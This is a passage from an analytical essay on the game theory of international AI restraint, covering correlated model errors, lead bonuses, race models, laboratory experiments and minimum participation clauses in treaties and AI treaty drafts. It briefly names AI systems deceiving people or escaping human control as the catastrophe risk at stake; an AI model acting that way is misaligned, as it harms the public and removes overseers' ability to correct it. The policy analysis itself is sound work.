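The most useful number to know is the chance that a second programme would cause a disaster, given that a first one would. For the five programmes above, this chance is 10% if the risks are independent, about 53% in the mixed case and 100% if the risk is fully shared. The higher it is, the less danger a second programme adds. In Conitzer's game with *r* at 3/2, restraint becomes a coordination game if this chance is above one third and two disasters would be no worse than one.

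Nobody can measure this directly, but researchers have measured whether AI systems from different developers make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If the same is true of dangerous failures, the risks from different developers' systems may become more correlated as the systems improve.

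*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Overlapping training data and similar training methods and designs could all contribute. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training, which makes the figures harder to interpret.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that such correlations can shrink greatly, and in some cases become slightly negative, once researchers allow for some questions being harder than others. They also found that this adjustment can hide real similarity when the models being compared are too much alike. For one of their main datasets, they can't yet tell which explanation is right.

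When assessing AI restraint, we want to measure shared difficulty too. If every programme failed because very capable systems are hard to control, the failures would coincide even if the developers had nothing else in common. The unadjusted correlations are therefore more relevant than the adjusted ones, but they are still weak evidence because a wrong answer on a test is very different from a disaster.

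Researchers could get better evidence by checking whether the same kinds of deception or loss of control appear in systems that different developers trained separately, and whether a remedy that works for one system also works for the others. If developers rely on the same cheap alignment techniques, Dung and Mai's analysis gives some reason to expect their systems to fail in the same ways. Theft by an employee or misuse by a customer seems more likely to be specific to one firm. Restraint may therefore be closer to a weakest-link good for misalignment and closer to a summation good for theft and misuse.

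Incident records could also test whether danger depends mainly on the leader, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. Their model would gain support if almost all serious incidents came from the most capable systems of the time. If systems well behind the frontier caused them just as often, the number of programmes would matter more. The comparison would be reliable only if developers used a common definition of an incident and reported those involving unreleased systems too.

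## Military and economic advantage as a private gain from defecting

Most of the examples so far, like Conitzer's game, assume that one party's AI programme affects the others only through the danger it creates. But a state that built powerful AI while others held back might also gain power over them. This would be a relative advantage, meaning the military or economic gain from being ahead of others, as distinct from a state's absolute gains.

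When all states hold back on frontier AI, they supply a public good, safety from an AI catastrophe, but each gives up a chance to get ahead of the others. A lead is a private gain because one state can only move ahead if others fall behind. Defecting rarely offers this kind of advantage in the cases discussed so far. For example, a country that keeps burning coal while its neighbours cut back gets cheaper electricity, but it doesn't usually gain the power to dictate to them.

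### The lead bonus

In the earlier example with ten states, one programme does all the damage. A state gains 1 by running a programme, and every state loses 3 if any programme runs. Suppose a state also receives a lead bonus if it is the only one running a programme. If two or more run programmes, no state is clearly ahead, so none gets the bonus.

| What the other nine states do | Payoff from restraining | Payoff from running, no bonus | Payoff from running, bonus of 2.5 |
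|---|---|---|---|
| All nine restrain | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |
| At least one runs | −3 | −2 | −2 |

Universal restraint is an equilibrium as long as 1 plus the bonus is at most 3. With a bonus of 2.5, a lone defector gets 0.5 instead of 0, and each state does better by running a programme whatever the others do, so all ten run one and each gets −2. The bonus turns the coordination game into a prisoners' dilemma. Assurances no longer help, because even a government certain that the others will hold back wants to go ahead.

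The world as a whole gains nothing from the bonus if the leader gains power that the other nine states lose. If those nine lose 2.5 between them, the ten states' total payoff is −29, the same as when a lone defector gets no bonus.

A smaller bonus leaves universal restraint as an equilibrium but makes it harder to reach, because each state needs more confidence in the others.

| Lead bonus | Required chance that all nine others restrain | Required chance for each one, if they choose independently |
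|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 96% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

These figures leave out whatever the restraining states lose to a leader, which would make restraint riskier still. A larger catastrophe would make defecting less tempting. If each state would lose 30 instead of 3, a lone defector would gain only if the bonus were above 29. A penalty for defecting, such as lost trade, would also remove the temptation if it were at least as large as the defector's net gain, which is 0.5 when the bonus is 2.5.

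If restraint is a summation good, a state already gains by defecting when all others show restraint, so the military and economic advantage of a lead only adds to the temptation. That advantage matters most if restraint is otherwise a weakest-link good, because it can remove the main reason for optimism about such goods, which is that no state gains by defecting while all the others show restraint.

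### Relative and absolute gains

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how much states care about being ahead. Liberal institutionalists assume that states mainly want to do well in absolute terms, and conclude that institutions can help them cooperate. Realists give more weight to the lack of a higher authority to protect states. Grieco (1988) argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that institutionalists had misunderstood how the lack of such an authority inhibits cooperation. In the realist view, a state may refuse a deal that benefits it because the deal would benefit a rival more.

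Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, replied that concern about relative gains has narrower effects than realists suppose. It does impede cooperation between two states, but it matters much less if the absolute payoffs don't already form a prisoners' dilemma, and even less when there are more than two competitors.

In the ten-state example without a lead bonus, suppose a government subtracts a fraction *r* of the other states' average payoff from its own. It ignores their payoffs if *r* is 0 and cares only about its relative position if *r* is 1. A lone defector gets −2 while the others get −3, so it values the outcome at −2 + 3*r*. It prefers this to universal restraint only if *r* is above two thirds, so a government would have to care a great deal about its relative position to accept a disaster just because others would suffer more.

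The number of states might matter. Suppose a trade deal would bring one state a gain of 2 and its partner a gain of 3. If they are the only two states, the first falls behind by 1. If there are ten states, it still falls behind its partner, but it moves ahead of the eight outside the deal.

An AI lead differs from a trade deal because a state that defected would pull ahead of all the others at once. In the calculation above, *r* has to exceed two thirds whether there are two states or ten. Snidal also allowed that relative gains may affect cooperation when a few states are most central. This seems to describe frontier AI, where, according to the research institute Chatham House, the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else.

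The argument continued in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case, and Snidal offered a further proof that his result about the number of states didn't depend on them. Mosher reopened the question in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003) by assuming that states compare percentage gains and that new states form when existing ones break up. Relative gains can then keep inhibiting cooperation as the number of states rises. The assumption about break-ups has little bearing on AI, because states become able to build frontier systems as the technology spreads.

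Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face, where others had traced it to their preferences. This is probably the most useful way to think about AI. A government that believes a rival could use a lead in AI against it has reason to fear that lead, even if it isn't envious. If something prevented the rival from using the lead that way, the same government might be content with its absolute gains.

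### Nuclear weapons and mutual restraint

States have already tried to agree not to acquire a technology that would give them power over others. Barrett classifies nuclear non-proliferation as mutual restraint, along with test bans and the non-use of nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good*, which reproduces the classification, notes that this restraint is difficult because many countries have strong incentives to keep a nuclear deterrent even though it is expensive.

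Most states have gone without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits all its other members not to acquire the weapons. A country that built a bomb might gain an advantage over its neighbours, but only until they built their own. If it wants a bomb mainly because it fears those neighbours, it faces a coordination game, in which their restraint gives it a reason to hold back too. Protection by a nuclear-armed ally reduces what a bomb would be worth to it. Some governments joined on the treaty's standard terms, while others wanted further inducements.

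This record is encouraging, but an AI agreement would have to go further. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five most advanced nuclear powers keep their weapons, requiring them only to pursue negotiations on disarmament. An agreement on frontier AI would have to restrain the leaders first, and they have the most to gain from staying ahead.

Non-proliferation also survives failures that might ruin AI restraint. India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea tested them after announcing its withdrawal. Each new nuclear state adds to the danger, but restraint by the rest still has value. In this respect, non-proliferation is closer to a summation good than a weakest-link one.

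### Races to be first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), an early model of an AI race, has several teams competing to build the first powerful system. Each team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer safety precautions. Adding teams can increase the danger, as can greater enmity between them, meaning how much each would mind another team winning. The danger also rises when the teams know more about one another's capabilities.

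Later models differ on whether fear of catastrophe can stop such a race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation found that mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first, which is essentially the condition on the lead bonus.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race already under way, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. Two identical players can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at all intellectual work. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and the first player receives its value, *V*. Otherwise both players lose *D*. If the second player gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

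- first to deploy: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- second: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares them. Each player prefers to be first whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, no matter how large *D* is.

Suppose the system is 80% likely to be safe, deployment costs 1 and a catastrophe would cost each player 100. A player prefers being first to being second once *V* exceeds 1.25, but the first player expects a profit from deploying only once *V* exceeds 26.25. Tan calls the range in between the suicide region. If the catastrophe would cost 1,000, the upper limit rises to 251.25 and the lower one stays at 1.25, so the region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

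Beliefs about safety can make the race worse. Suppose a player thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe but its rival's only 70%. If *D* is 100, it would expect to lose 21 by deploying a system of no value and 30 by letting the rival deploy first. Greater fear of a catastrophe therefore makes it more eager to deploy before the rival.

However, these comparisons leave out the case where neither player deploys and both get 0. If *V* is 10, the first player expects −13 and the second −20, both far worse than mutual restraint. Tan excludes this outcome by treating the rival's acceleration as given. The same cancellation occurs in the ten-state example. If another state is already running a programme, a state chooses between −2 and −3, and a larger catastrophe would lower both payoffs equally. Tan's result therefore describes what players do when each expects the other to go ahead, but doesn't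 show that they must expect it.

If *V* is rising and both players know that deployment will eventually be profitable, neither wants to deploy second. Each then plans to move slightly earlier than the other, so the planned date keeps getting earlier. To stop this, an agreement would have to convince each side that the other was not about to deploy.

Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence depends on the same assumption. The model's threshold for a nuclear first strike rises with the cost of war. Using the numbers above, that threshold would be 26.25, the same as the point at which deploying AGI becomes profitable. A state that holds back in a nuclear standoff can expect its rival to hold back too, because the rival fears retaliation. Tan thinks no comparable threat restrains a rival developing AI.

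Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to be first. In the numerical example, guaranteeing the second player about 49% of the system's value would delay deployment until the two players together could expect to gain from it. A liability of 200 on any player that deployed an unsafe system would have the same effect. Tan concedes that nobody could post enough collateral to cover a global catastrophe, but smaller liabilities would still help.

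### How much of the speed comes from wanting to win

A developer may race because it wants its profits sooner, because it ignores the harm to others, or because it wants to beat its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these motives in a model of three competing AI labs. The model covers the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

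The table shows what happens when the labs race, when Gan removes one of the causes of racing, and when a common rule sets the pace that is best for the three labs together. (The 37 months follow from the model's formula.)

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race but count all the harm their speed adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
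| Labs race but speed doesn't help them win | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest would slow the labs dramatically, and so would making them count all the harm they add, so the share of the danger we attribute to the contest depends on which change comes first. When Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule closes. If the labs already count all the harm they add, removing the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two figures is 65%, but it falls to 44% when Gan assumes that racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

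These figures come from a scenario, not from measurements of real labs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of that spending the other motives can't explain. Even at that strength, the contest is far from winner-take-all. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level. At least in this model, labs can race dangerously fast for a lead that isn't decisive.

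Restraint by a single lab helps, but much less than a common rule. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce their capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. States may behave differently, since a government might value military superiority more than a firm values market leadership.

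### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played an AI race online in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100, and players who tied shared it.

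The winner could lose everything in a setback, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The rules may partly explain why the higher risk had so little effect. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, a player could beat an always-Safe rival by choosing Unsafe once. This carried only a 10% risk of a setback even in the most dangerous version, and raised the player's expected payoff from 59 to about 99.

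The finding about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis done afterwards. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, an effect that was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). In another version, the effect was slightly smaller and not significant (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again rose slightly with their lead.

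The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. Among players who were level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People would behave this way in a coordination game, though the analysis doesn't prove that one player's move caused the other's. The experiment also doesn't represent shared catastrophes well, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

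In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play the same race and versions with up to five players. Models differed in how they responded to rivals and to their position in the race, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some agents could recall the rules but lost track of the state of the game, so their choices are weak evidence of what people or governments would do.

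### Whether anyone can win

The case for racing depends on a lead being large, lasting and controllable. Tan assumes that the first state to succeed would dominate all the others in every domain. If this is right, a state that holds back alone gives up its independence and may not prevent the catastrophe, since a rival could still cause it.

The opposing argument is that if people lose control of the system, the leader suffers with everyone else and never enjoys its advantage. This risk makes the lead bonus worth less, because the state receives it only if the system stays under control. The table keeps the expected loss at 3 for each state, as in the ten-state example, but assumes that a state that loses control gets neither its gain of 1 nor the bonus.

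| Chance of losing control | Loss to each state if it happens | Bonus that would tempt a lone state |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | Above 2.3 |
| 50% | 6 | Above 5 |
| 90% | 3.3 | Above 29 |

Two governments could therefore agree on the expected damage and the value of a lead, yet disagree about whether to hold back, because one is more confident of staying in control. Evidence that developers couldn't control a system would reduce the temptation to build it first, while evidence that they could would make it seem safer but also more attractive as a source of power.

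Rivals might also stop any state from getting far enough ahead to benefit from its lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state making a bid for dominance through AI would invite sabotage, and that this threat could deter it from trying. Suppose that rivals would destroy a lone state's programme with probability *s*, before it became either useful or dangerous, and that the state would then lose 1. With a lead bonus of 2.5, the state expects 0.5(1 − *s*) − *s* from going ahead, which is negative when *s* is above one third. Without the loss from sabotage, the state's expected payoff would never be negative, so the threat would not deter it.

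Sabotage has an advantage over most ways of enforcing an agreement because a single successful saboteur protects everyone. This makes stopping a defector's programme a best-shot good, which a state that feared domination might supply alone. But the saboteur would have to find the programme in time, reach it, and accept the risk of starting a war. Attacking a harmless project by mistake could also be a disaster.

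Better information may not make deterrence more stable. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from success, because each can see that the other isn't about to deploy. But a state that sees its rival about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system of its own or, if sabotage is possible, attack.

### How governments describe the stakes

In July 2026, US President Donald Trump told reporters that America must be the leading superpower in AI, as GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) recounts. "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," he said. That month, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent AI risks.

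We can't tell from these statements how either government would act. A leader may talk about winning to justify spending, and a government that thought it was behind would have reason to call for restraint whatever it believed about the danger. But Trump's remark suggests that he sees a large bonus for leading, and Chatham House describes the main goal of the competition as an advantage that rivals could not match.

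GCSP argues that self-preservation could still bring the two powers together, since no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe. It notes that states with very different world views have cooperated on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. Of these, only cooperation on nuclear proliferation involved giving up a major source of military power, so it is the most relevant precedent.

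Government agreements so far are consistent with wanting both safety and a lead. In September 2026, for example, Trump and the leaders of six firms that make AI or chips signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits the firms to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by independent board committees, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, audits could lower the risk by increasing safety research, but the labs would still gain as much as before from speeding up.

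An international limit would face further obstacles. Chatham House thinks that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. It suggests that lasting cooperation may come only after a crisis. Tan, however, predicts that even a serious accident would not slow the race unless it changed the rewards for winning. But a crisis that frightened both governments might persuade each that the other was now willing to stop, and Tan's model doesn't include that change of expectations.

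## Minimum participation clauses

Governments that are each willing to restrain themselves if the others do can write that condition into a treaty. A minimum participation clause delays a treaty's obligations until named states, or a set number or share of states, have joined. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012) note in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* that almost all international environmental treaties have one.

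### Making every state pivotal

In the ten-state example where restraint is a summation good, a programme gives its own state a benefit of 1 and harms every state by 0.3. Suppose the ten states negotiate a treaty that requires restraint but binds none of them until all ten have ratified (formally accepted) it.

| What the other nine states do | Payoff from joining | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
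| All nine join | 0 | −2 |
| At least one refuses | −2 | −2 |

Without the clause, a state could leave restraint to the other nine and get 0.7. With it, a single refusal keeps all ten programmes running and gives the refuser −2, so every state joins.

Joining is also safe, because if another state refuses, the states that have ratified can continue their programmes and are no worse off for having joined. The treaty can still fail, because once two states refuse, neither can bring it into force by joining alone, so neither loses anything by continuing to refuse.

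The protection offered by a minimum participation clause matters more if one programme can do all the damage, because without the clause each of the ten states has to be about 89% sure that each of the others will restrain before it does so itself. With the clause, a state gives up nothing until all the others are bound too. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), a study of treaty ratification, presents such clauses as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate.

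### Would the others really wait?

The clause works only if the states that have joined would abandon the treaty when one state refuses. Suppose nine have ratified and the tenth refuses. If the nine follow the clause, each gets −2. If they sign a new treaty and restrain without the tenth, each gets −0.3. They would prefer the new treaty, so their threat isn't credible, and the tenth state can expect 0.7 by refusing instead of the 0 it would get by joining.

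The same is true if a second state refuses, since the remaining eight would get −0.6 each by going ahead. It stays true down to four states, which would get −1.8 each. Three states would do better to run their programmes, so a clause that requires four is credible. But four states would have formed a stable coalition without any clause.

Refusing is worth the risk only if the refuser is more than 74% sure that the others will go ahead. Delay can also hurt it. If the payoffs are yearly and the interest rate is 5%, refusing is worthwhile only if the other nine give in within about six years. But each of the nine loses 1.7 a year by waiting, which makes it hard for them to hold out that long.

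The European Union has made several conditional offers on climate change, which Barrett (2008) describes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. In 1992 its predecessor, the European Community, proposed a carbon and energy tax on condition that other rich countries adopted one. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. In 2007 the EU promised to cut emissions by 20% whatever others did and by 30% if other industrialised countries did the same. The EU could no longer use the first 20% to induce other countries to act, because they would benefit from it anyway.

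The threat to drop the agreement if too few states join is more credible when restraint is a weakest-link good, because nine states gain nothing by restraining while a tenth runs a programme. In the treaty experiment by Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, players rejected nearly all incomplete agreements when one outsider's low choice would have left them with nothing.

Even a credible clause doesn't make states comply after they have joined. Suppose a state also gets a lead bonus of 2.5 if it runs the only programme. It will still ratify a treaty that needs all ten states to join, because refusing leaves it with −2. But once the others are restraining, it can get 0.5 by secretly running a programme.

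The clause also doesn't stop a state from leaving. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't end just because its membership falls below the number needed to start it, unless the treaty says otherwise. A state could therefore ratify, wait for the obligations to begin and then withdraw. Negotiators could add a rule that releases everyone if membership falls too low, but under summation the remaining members would again be tempted to keep contributing anyway.

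### Which threshold would states choose?

In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) let the countries set the threshold themselves. The countries first agree on a minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. In equilibrium, the clause sustains a coalition of some of the countries.

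This helps explain why countries that don't intend to sign may still agree to a clause, as Carraro and colleagues observed in a 2003 version of the paper. In the ten-state summation example, an outsider gets −0.8 if four states restrain and 0.1 if a clause brings in seven. It therefore has good reason to vote for a minimum of seven, even if it hopes to be one of the three left out.

A state may also have to vote on the minimum number of members before it knows whether it will be one. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, assume that each player expects the same chance of becoming a member. On that assumption, the ten states' average payoff would be −1.2 with a minimum of four, −0.6 with seven and 0 with ten, so they would all vote for ten. If the world could safely tolerate three programmes, as in the earlier threshold example,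 the average payoff would be 0.3 with a minimum of seven and 0 with ten, so they would vote for seven.

These predictions assume that states will respect the minimum they choose. They also treat states as identical, but differences between states matter in practice. A survey of delegates to climate negotiations, *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour high minimums, possibly because a high minimum makes a small country's signature more valuable than its share of emissions would.

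### Voting and joining in the laboratory

McEvoy and colleagues tested their predictions with 72 people, who played 20 rounds in groups of six. In each round, the group voted on a threshold, and then its members decided one by one whether to join. In half the groups, every contribution helped, so the group earned most if all six joined. In the other half, contributions beyond the third added nothing, so the group earned most with three members.

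| | Six members best | Three members best |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the group chose the best threshold | 72% | 49% |
| How often an agreement formed once the group had chosen that threshold | 95% | 47% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 88% | 69% |

The clause worked well when it required everyone to join. In three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no clause, groups earned between 22% and 61% of the maximum.

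When three members were enough to form an agreement, people often blocked agreements that would have benefited them. With identical payoffs, each member of a three-person agreement earned 13.5, up from 10 with no agreement, but each of the three outsiders earned 23.5. Groups that had chosen a threshold of three failed to reach it 31 times. In 18 of those cases, the person who blocked the agreement had voted for that threshold.

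McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of inequality. Someone who won't accept earning less than the free riders may vote for a three-member agreement in the hope of staying outside it, then refuse to sign when their signature is needed. The evidence comes from only 12 groups, but it suggests governments may demand more participation than the danger requires because they don't want rivals exempted.

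Nobody in that experiment could waive the threshold, so it didn't test whether the threat was credible. Gerber and colleagues came closer to testing this by letting players in groups of four sign an agreement to contribute everything they had. The agreement needed all four members in some groups and only three in others. In a third version, players first tried for all four, knowing that three would be enough in a second attempt.

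| Rule | Number of groups | Rounds with four members | Rounds with three members | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 17 | 57% | 0% | 13.6 |
| Three are enough | 16 | 9% | 35% | 9.3 |
| All four, then three as a fallback | 16 | 35% | 18% | 12.4 |

The lower threshold didn't produce more agreements, and the ones it produced were smaller. The fallback also reduced the share of rounds in which all four joined from 57% to 35%, but this difference was only weakly significant.

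Still, the fallback did much less harm than the credibility argument implies. After a failed first attempt, players reached an agreement only about 30% of the time, less often than groups that had needed three from the start. Gerber and colleagues suggest that the failure made players suspect a free rider, whom some of them didn't want to reward. Resentment may therefore make a threat more credible than the payoffs imply. It is much less certain that governments would give up protection from a catastrophe for the same reason.

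### Counting, weighing and naming

A clause can count states, weigh them by their share of the problem, or name them. Many treaties combine two of these methods.

| Treaty | Needed for entry into force | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three named states and 40 others | 1968 | 1970 |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states with two thirds of the 1986 consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals | 1987 | 1989 |
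| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | 1996 | No |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, with 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 1997 | 2005 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 states with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | 2015 | 2016 |

A clause that only counts ratifications doesn't ensure that the states that matter will join. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed 50 ratifications and entered into force in 2021 with no nuclear-armed members.

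Weighing states by their share solves this problem, but the percentage determines which of them can block the treaty. With a 55% threshold, a state can block it alone only if it has more than 45% of the total. The United States had about 36% of the emissions that counted towards Kyoto's threshold, so the protocol could still enter into force after the US refused to ratify it in 2001. The other countries had about 64% between them, only nine percentage points above the threshold. After that, Russia, with about 17%, could block the treaty alone, and Canada and Japan could block it together.

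Canada and Japan made generous credit for the carbon absorbed by forests and land a condition of ratifying Kyoto. Barrett attributes this to their fear that industry would move to countries without limits, but the minimum participation clause must also have given them more bargaining power. Kyoto entered into force more than seven years after its adoption, once Russia had ratified it in 2004.

Barrett concludes that Kyoto's conditional obligations did little to change behaviour. Russia had received more emission allowances than it needed, and developing countries had no emission limits. Canada ratified despite a demanding target, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above it. The clause helped determine when the treaty took effect but gave its members little reason to comply.

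The Paris Agreement used nearly the same participation thresholds and entered into force in less than a year, but it required much less of countries, since the targets they set themselves weren't legally binding. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the agreement remained in force throughout.

The Montreal Protocol's clause also took effect quickly, but it probably contributed little to the treaty's success because, by Barrett's account, the main industrial countries wanted a ban anyway. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

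A named list guarantees that particular states will take part, but it gives each of them a veto. The 44 states listed in the test-ban treaty had nuclear power or research reactors and had taken part in the negotiations. Even if each were 98% likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only 41%. Naming a state can also antagonise it. India objected that the clause put pressure on it to join a treaty it had rejected, and it never signed.

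The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. None of the nine states is pivotal, because no single ratification would bring the treaty into force. They also lose little by waiting, because most nuclear powers stopped testing without it. In the first 25 years of this century, only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon. The treaty's monitoring network already operates, but on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force.

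The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a much shorter list. McEvoy and colleagues report that it required all five nuclear powers of the time to join, but the text names only the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. France and China did not join until 1992, and the treaty was still quite useful without them.

### What an AI clause could require

An agreement on AI restraint could require named capable states to join, or require members to have a certain combined share of the world's advanced computing power. Suppose one state has 70% of that power, a second has 15% and the rest share the remaining 15%. A threshold of 55% would let the agreement start without the second state. Only a threshold above 85% would make its participation necessary. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a data centre counts towards the state where it stands or the state whose firm owns it. Montreal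 and Kyoto avoided disputes over changing shares by using figures from a fixed year, but figures for AI chips could soon be out of date.

The number of states a clause should name depends on the type of good. If one programme can do all the damage, every capable state can already ruin the agreement by staying out, so naming those states gives them little extra power. If the risks add up, a long list would let any one named state block an agreement that could have been useful without it. A list that was right at signing might also leave out states that became capable before the agreement took effect.

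Published draft agreements include little about these choices. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 under headings that cover risk thresholds, regulation, types of agreement and five related processes, such as auditing and verification, but not entry into force.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, published a detailed draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later. None of the fifteen articles, as summarised there, sets a minimum number or share of states, but an agreement between two countries can't start without both, so in effect the draft requires two named states.

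The short list of required members makes it easier for the agreement to take effect, but other inducements have to bring in later members. In the full report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect the two powers to attract nearly all other states, using sanctions if necessary. They think that without enforcement elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

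A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gives states 120 days from entry into force to move large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities, but its closing articles set no minimum number of ratifications for entry into force. They do require a state to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before it withdraws, which would make it harder to join and then free ride.

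The wait before an AI agreement takes effect could be dangerous. The tentative draft counts any further training of a system built before entry into force as post-training, which it allows within a limit. Developers would therefore have reason to finish their most powerful systems while governments were still ratifying. If ratification took as long as Kyoto's, the systems the agreement was meant to prevent might exist before it took effect.

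Governments could agree to hold back before the agreement takes effect, but a state that refused to ratify would then already get much of the agreement's benefit, as the holdouts from the test-ban treaty do. One compromise would be a short period of restraint that ended on a fixed date unless the required states had ratified. The states that had ratified would be tempted to extend the deadline if restraint were a summation good, but would have little reason to if it were a weakest-link good and another state was already running a dangerous programme.

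## Technology standards that make joining worthwhile

Once a treaty is in force, outsiders still enjoy the safety that its members provide, even if the treaty has a minimum participation clause. Technical standards can give outsiders a stronger reason to join by offering a benefit that only members enjoy and that becomes more valuable as membership grows. Barrett argues in *The Paris Agreement* that the international system is very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination, and that climate negotiators should make more use of coordination.

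### Ten states and a common standard

Suppose each of ten states can adopt a standard. A state that adopts it loses 2 and gains 0.5 for every other state that adopts. A state that doesn't adopt gets 0.

| Other states that have adopted | Payoff from adopting |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 9 | 2.5 |

Nobody adopting is an equilibrium, because a lone adopter would lose 2. Everybody adopting is also an equilibrium, because a state that stayed out would forgo 2.5. The tipping point is four other adopters, where a state breaks even, and with five or more it gains by joining. If a treaty starts with six members, each of them therefore gains 0.5. A seventh state would gain 1 by joining, and the treaty spreads to all ten without penalties or payments.

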